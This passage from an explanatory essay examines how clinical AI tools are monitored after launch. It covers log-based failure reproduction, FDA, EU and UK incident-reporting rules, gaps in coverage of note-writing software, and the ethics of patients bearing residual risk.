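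Engineers can also use logs to try to reproduce a failure, running the logged input through the same version of the software as many times as necessary without putting a patient at risk. Drug investigators can rarely do this, because checking whether a drug caused a rash may require giving it to the patient again. A language model's answers vary between runs, so a single rerun without the failure is weak evidence that the software works correctly. If the software omits a warning in 5% of runs, it takes about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once. Reproducing the failure shows that the software can omit the warning, but not that the omission caused a particular patient's bleed.

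None of this works well for harms that take years to appear. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists auditing a tool when outcomes are late or scarce as one of the unsolved problems.

### What the law requires people to report

In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors' offices don't have to report, though anyone can do so voluntarily. The reports go into a public database long known as MAUDE.

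This system suits the pump better than the sepsis model. A model expected to catch 80% of cases hasn't obviously malfunctioned when it misses one. The fault is that it misses 67 cases in 100 instead of 20, which no single report can show. The database also doesn't record how often devices are used, so nobody can calculate rates from its reports. The FDA seems aware of the gap. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request doesn't require anyone to measure performance.

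European deadlines are shorter. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within ten, and a serious threat to public health within two. Great Britain has applied the same limits since June 2025. Both sets of rules also require manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This requirement suits AI better because it concerns rates. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months, though its duties for these systems are still being phased in. Six months would be too short for a missed cancer, because the Swedish breast screening trial had to wait up to two years for its interval cancers to appear.

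In the UK, these device rules don't cover software that only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review, because it does not count as a medical device, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This excludes many of the note-writing tools now spreading through hospitals. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened an investigation into their use and considers their effects on patient safety not fully understood (*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*, 2026).

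British clinicians and patients can report device problems through the Yellow Card scheme, but many clinicians don't know that it covers AI, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. According to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), an official call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls are more likely than most to be dissatisfied, but 73% is still a large majority.

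The commission that ran the exercise published its recommendations in September. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares its proposed staged authorisation to British learner drivers' L-plates, because a new model would work under close supervision before receiving fuller approval. The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, stronger enforcement powers and a public way to look up incidents involving a particular device. The government has promised a formal response to these proposals. A public list of incidents would be welcome, but it should include how often each device is used, or heavily used devices will look more dangerous than they are.

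### The objection that patients become test subjects

Relying on surveillance means accepting that a tool will harm some patients before anyone finds the fault. Those patients didn't volunteer for a test, and many won't know that software played a part. A critic can fairly argue that vendors and hospitals have shifted the risk of testing onto the people least able to refuse it, especially since *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found so few devices with a trial focused on outcomes that matter to patients.

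The usual reply is that no feasible pilot removes the need for monitoring after launch. A pilot would need 30,000 closely checked uses to be fairly sure of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure, and a trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to show that a tool had doubled the rate of a harm that already occurs that often. Patients who might benefit would wait years for the result, and the software would probably have changed before the trial ended. Even a trial that large would have nearly a four in five chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure, if each patient in the tool group counts as one use.

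This reply is convincing for rare failures, but vendors shouldn't be able to use it for common ones. It doesn't excuse a sepsis model that misses two thirds of its cases, because almost any hospital could have found the problem by checking a few dozen patient records. The reply also holds only if somebody is monitoring the system. If a hospital keeps no logs and reads no reports, its patients run the same risk and nobody learns from it.

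Patients bear the remaining risk, so they have a reasonable claim to know about it. Patients who spoke to the UK commission wanted to be told when AI is involved in their care, and the commission also wants them to have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI often isn't clearly assigned, and proposes settling who investigates an incident, who tells the patient and how the patient can seek compensation. These questions are much easier to settle before launch than after an injury, when the hospital, the vendor and the doctor who signed the note each have a reason to blame the others.
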